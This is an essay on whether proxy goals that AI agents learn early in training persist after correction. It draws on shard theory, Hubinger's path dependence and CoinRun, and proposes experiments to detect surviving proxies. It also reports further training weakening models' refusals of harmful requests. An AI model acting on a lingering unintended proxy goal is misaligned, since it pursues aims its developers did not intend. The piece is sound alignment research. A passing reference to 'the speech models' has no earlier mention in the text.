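Shard theory, proposed by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, is a prominent attempt to reason from human learning to the goals of AI systems. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, describes it as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains that the theory treats values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, which Turner and Pope call shards. If someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, for example, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, and a "friendship" shard forms.

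*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same idea to AI agents. In CoinRun, reward would strengthen whatever the agent was doing when it reached the coin, which was going right. This could explain why a goal returns in a familiar context, much as context affects which of several competing ideas a person uses. But reinforcement alone gives no special protection to the shard that formed first. The comparison with people is also debatable, since they have innate drives and learn many of their values from others.

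Langosco and colleagues liken proxy goals to the human desire for food and love, which evolution produced while selecting for having descendants. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution is a bad analogy for how AI systems gain capabilities, partly because each generation's learning is lost when it dies. A network keeps adjusting the same weights, so childhood is a better comparison in this respect.

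Hubinger instead starts from the training process. He contrasts high path dependence, where the final model depends on what it learned along the way, with low path dependence, where similar training runs arrive at much the same solution. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* says that with maximum path dependence, circuits learned early "are never outright deleted", while with minimum path dependence, better circuits often destroy and replace them. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence. Even in one high path dependence scenario he considers, training connects the model's behaviour directly to its understanding of the intended goal and "the old proxies die out", so the early proxies would be replaced.

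The order of training can also matter without the earliest material having the most influence. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that behaved alike after their first round of post-training but had seen different material at the end of pretraining. The same further training then weakened their refusals of harmful requests by different amounts. The material from late in pretraining had therefore affected the models in a way that didn't show in their behaviour until the further training.

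None of the works discussed here compares proxy goals in AI with children's intuitive theories, though someone may have done so elsewhere.

### Signs that a proxy has survived

A version of CoinRun could test the analogy more directly. Agents would start in the middle of each level. Half would first train with the coin always at the right-hand end, and half with it always at the left. The two proxies, going right and going left, are mirror images, so neither is simpler. All the agents would then train with coins anywhere, until they reliably turned away from their old direction when the coin was on the other side.

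The researchers would then remove the coin or make it hard to see. If the agents that began with coins on the right still tended to go right, and the others still tended to go left, their first training would still be influencing them. Agents trained only on scattered coins would show whether the game itself favours a direction. The second stage would have to continue long after the agents had stopped making mistakes, preferably both with and without weight decay, to rule out an unfinished correction. A tendency that levelled off would be evidence for coexistence, while one that kept shrinking towards zero would be evidence for slow replacement.

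There would be good evidence that the early proxy persists if part of the network already produced the old behaviour before the correction, and removing that part after the correction stopped the agent from drifting in its old direction without making it worse at finding coins. This would be better evidence than a trace of the first stage inside the network. *Commutator Memory* (2026) reports that the order of two updates leaves its own mark on a language model's weights even when their content is the same. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a model learned to report which of two training stages had introduced a name, and was right 79.8% of the time. Neither result means that the model still acts on what it learned first. Faster relearning would not be enough either, as the speech models showed.

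An experiment could test whether a proxy gains an advantage from being learned first. Some agents would learn to go left, then right, and then to find coins anywhere, while others would learn right before left. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a similar design for language models, comparing several sequences of training because a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from what the model inherited from earlier training. As in the proposed game with three rules, coming first would seem to matter if agents went in the direction they had learned first when there was no coin. If they went in the direction they had learned second, old proxies might still survive, but the earliest one would have no advantage.
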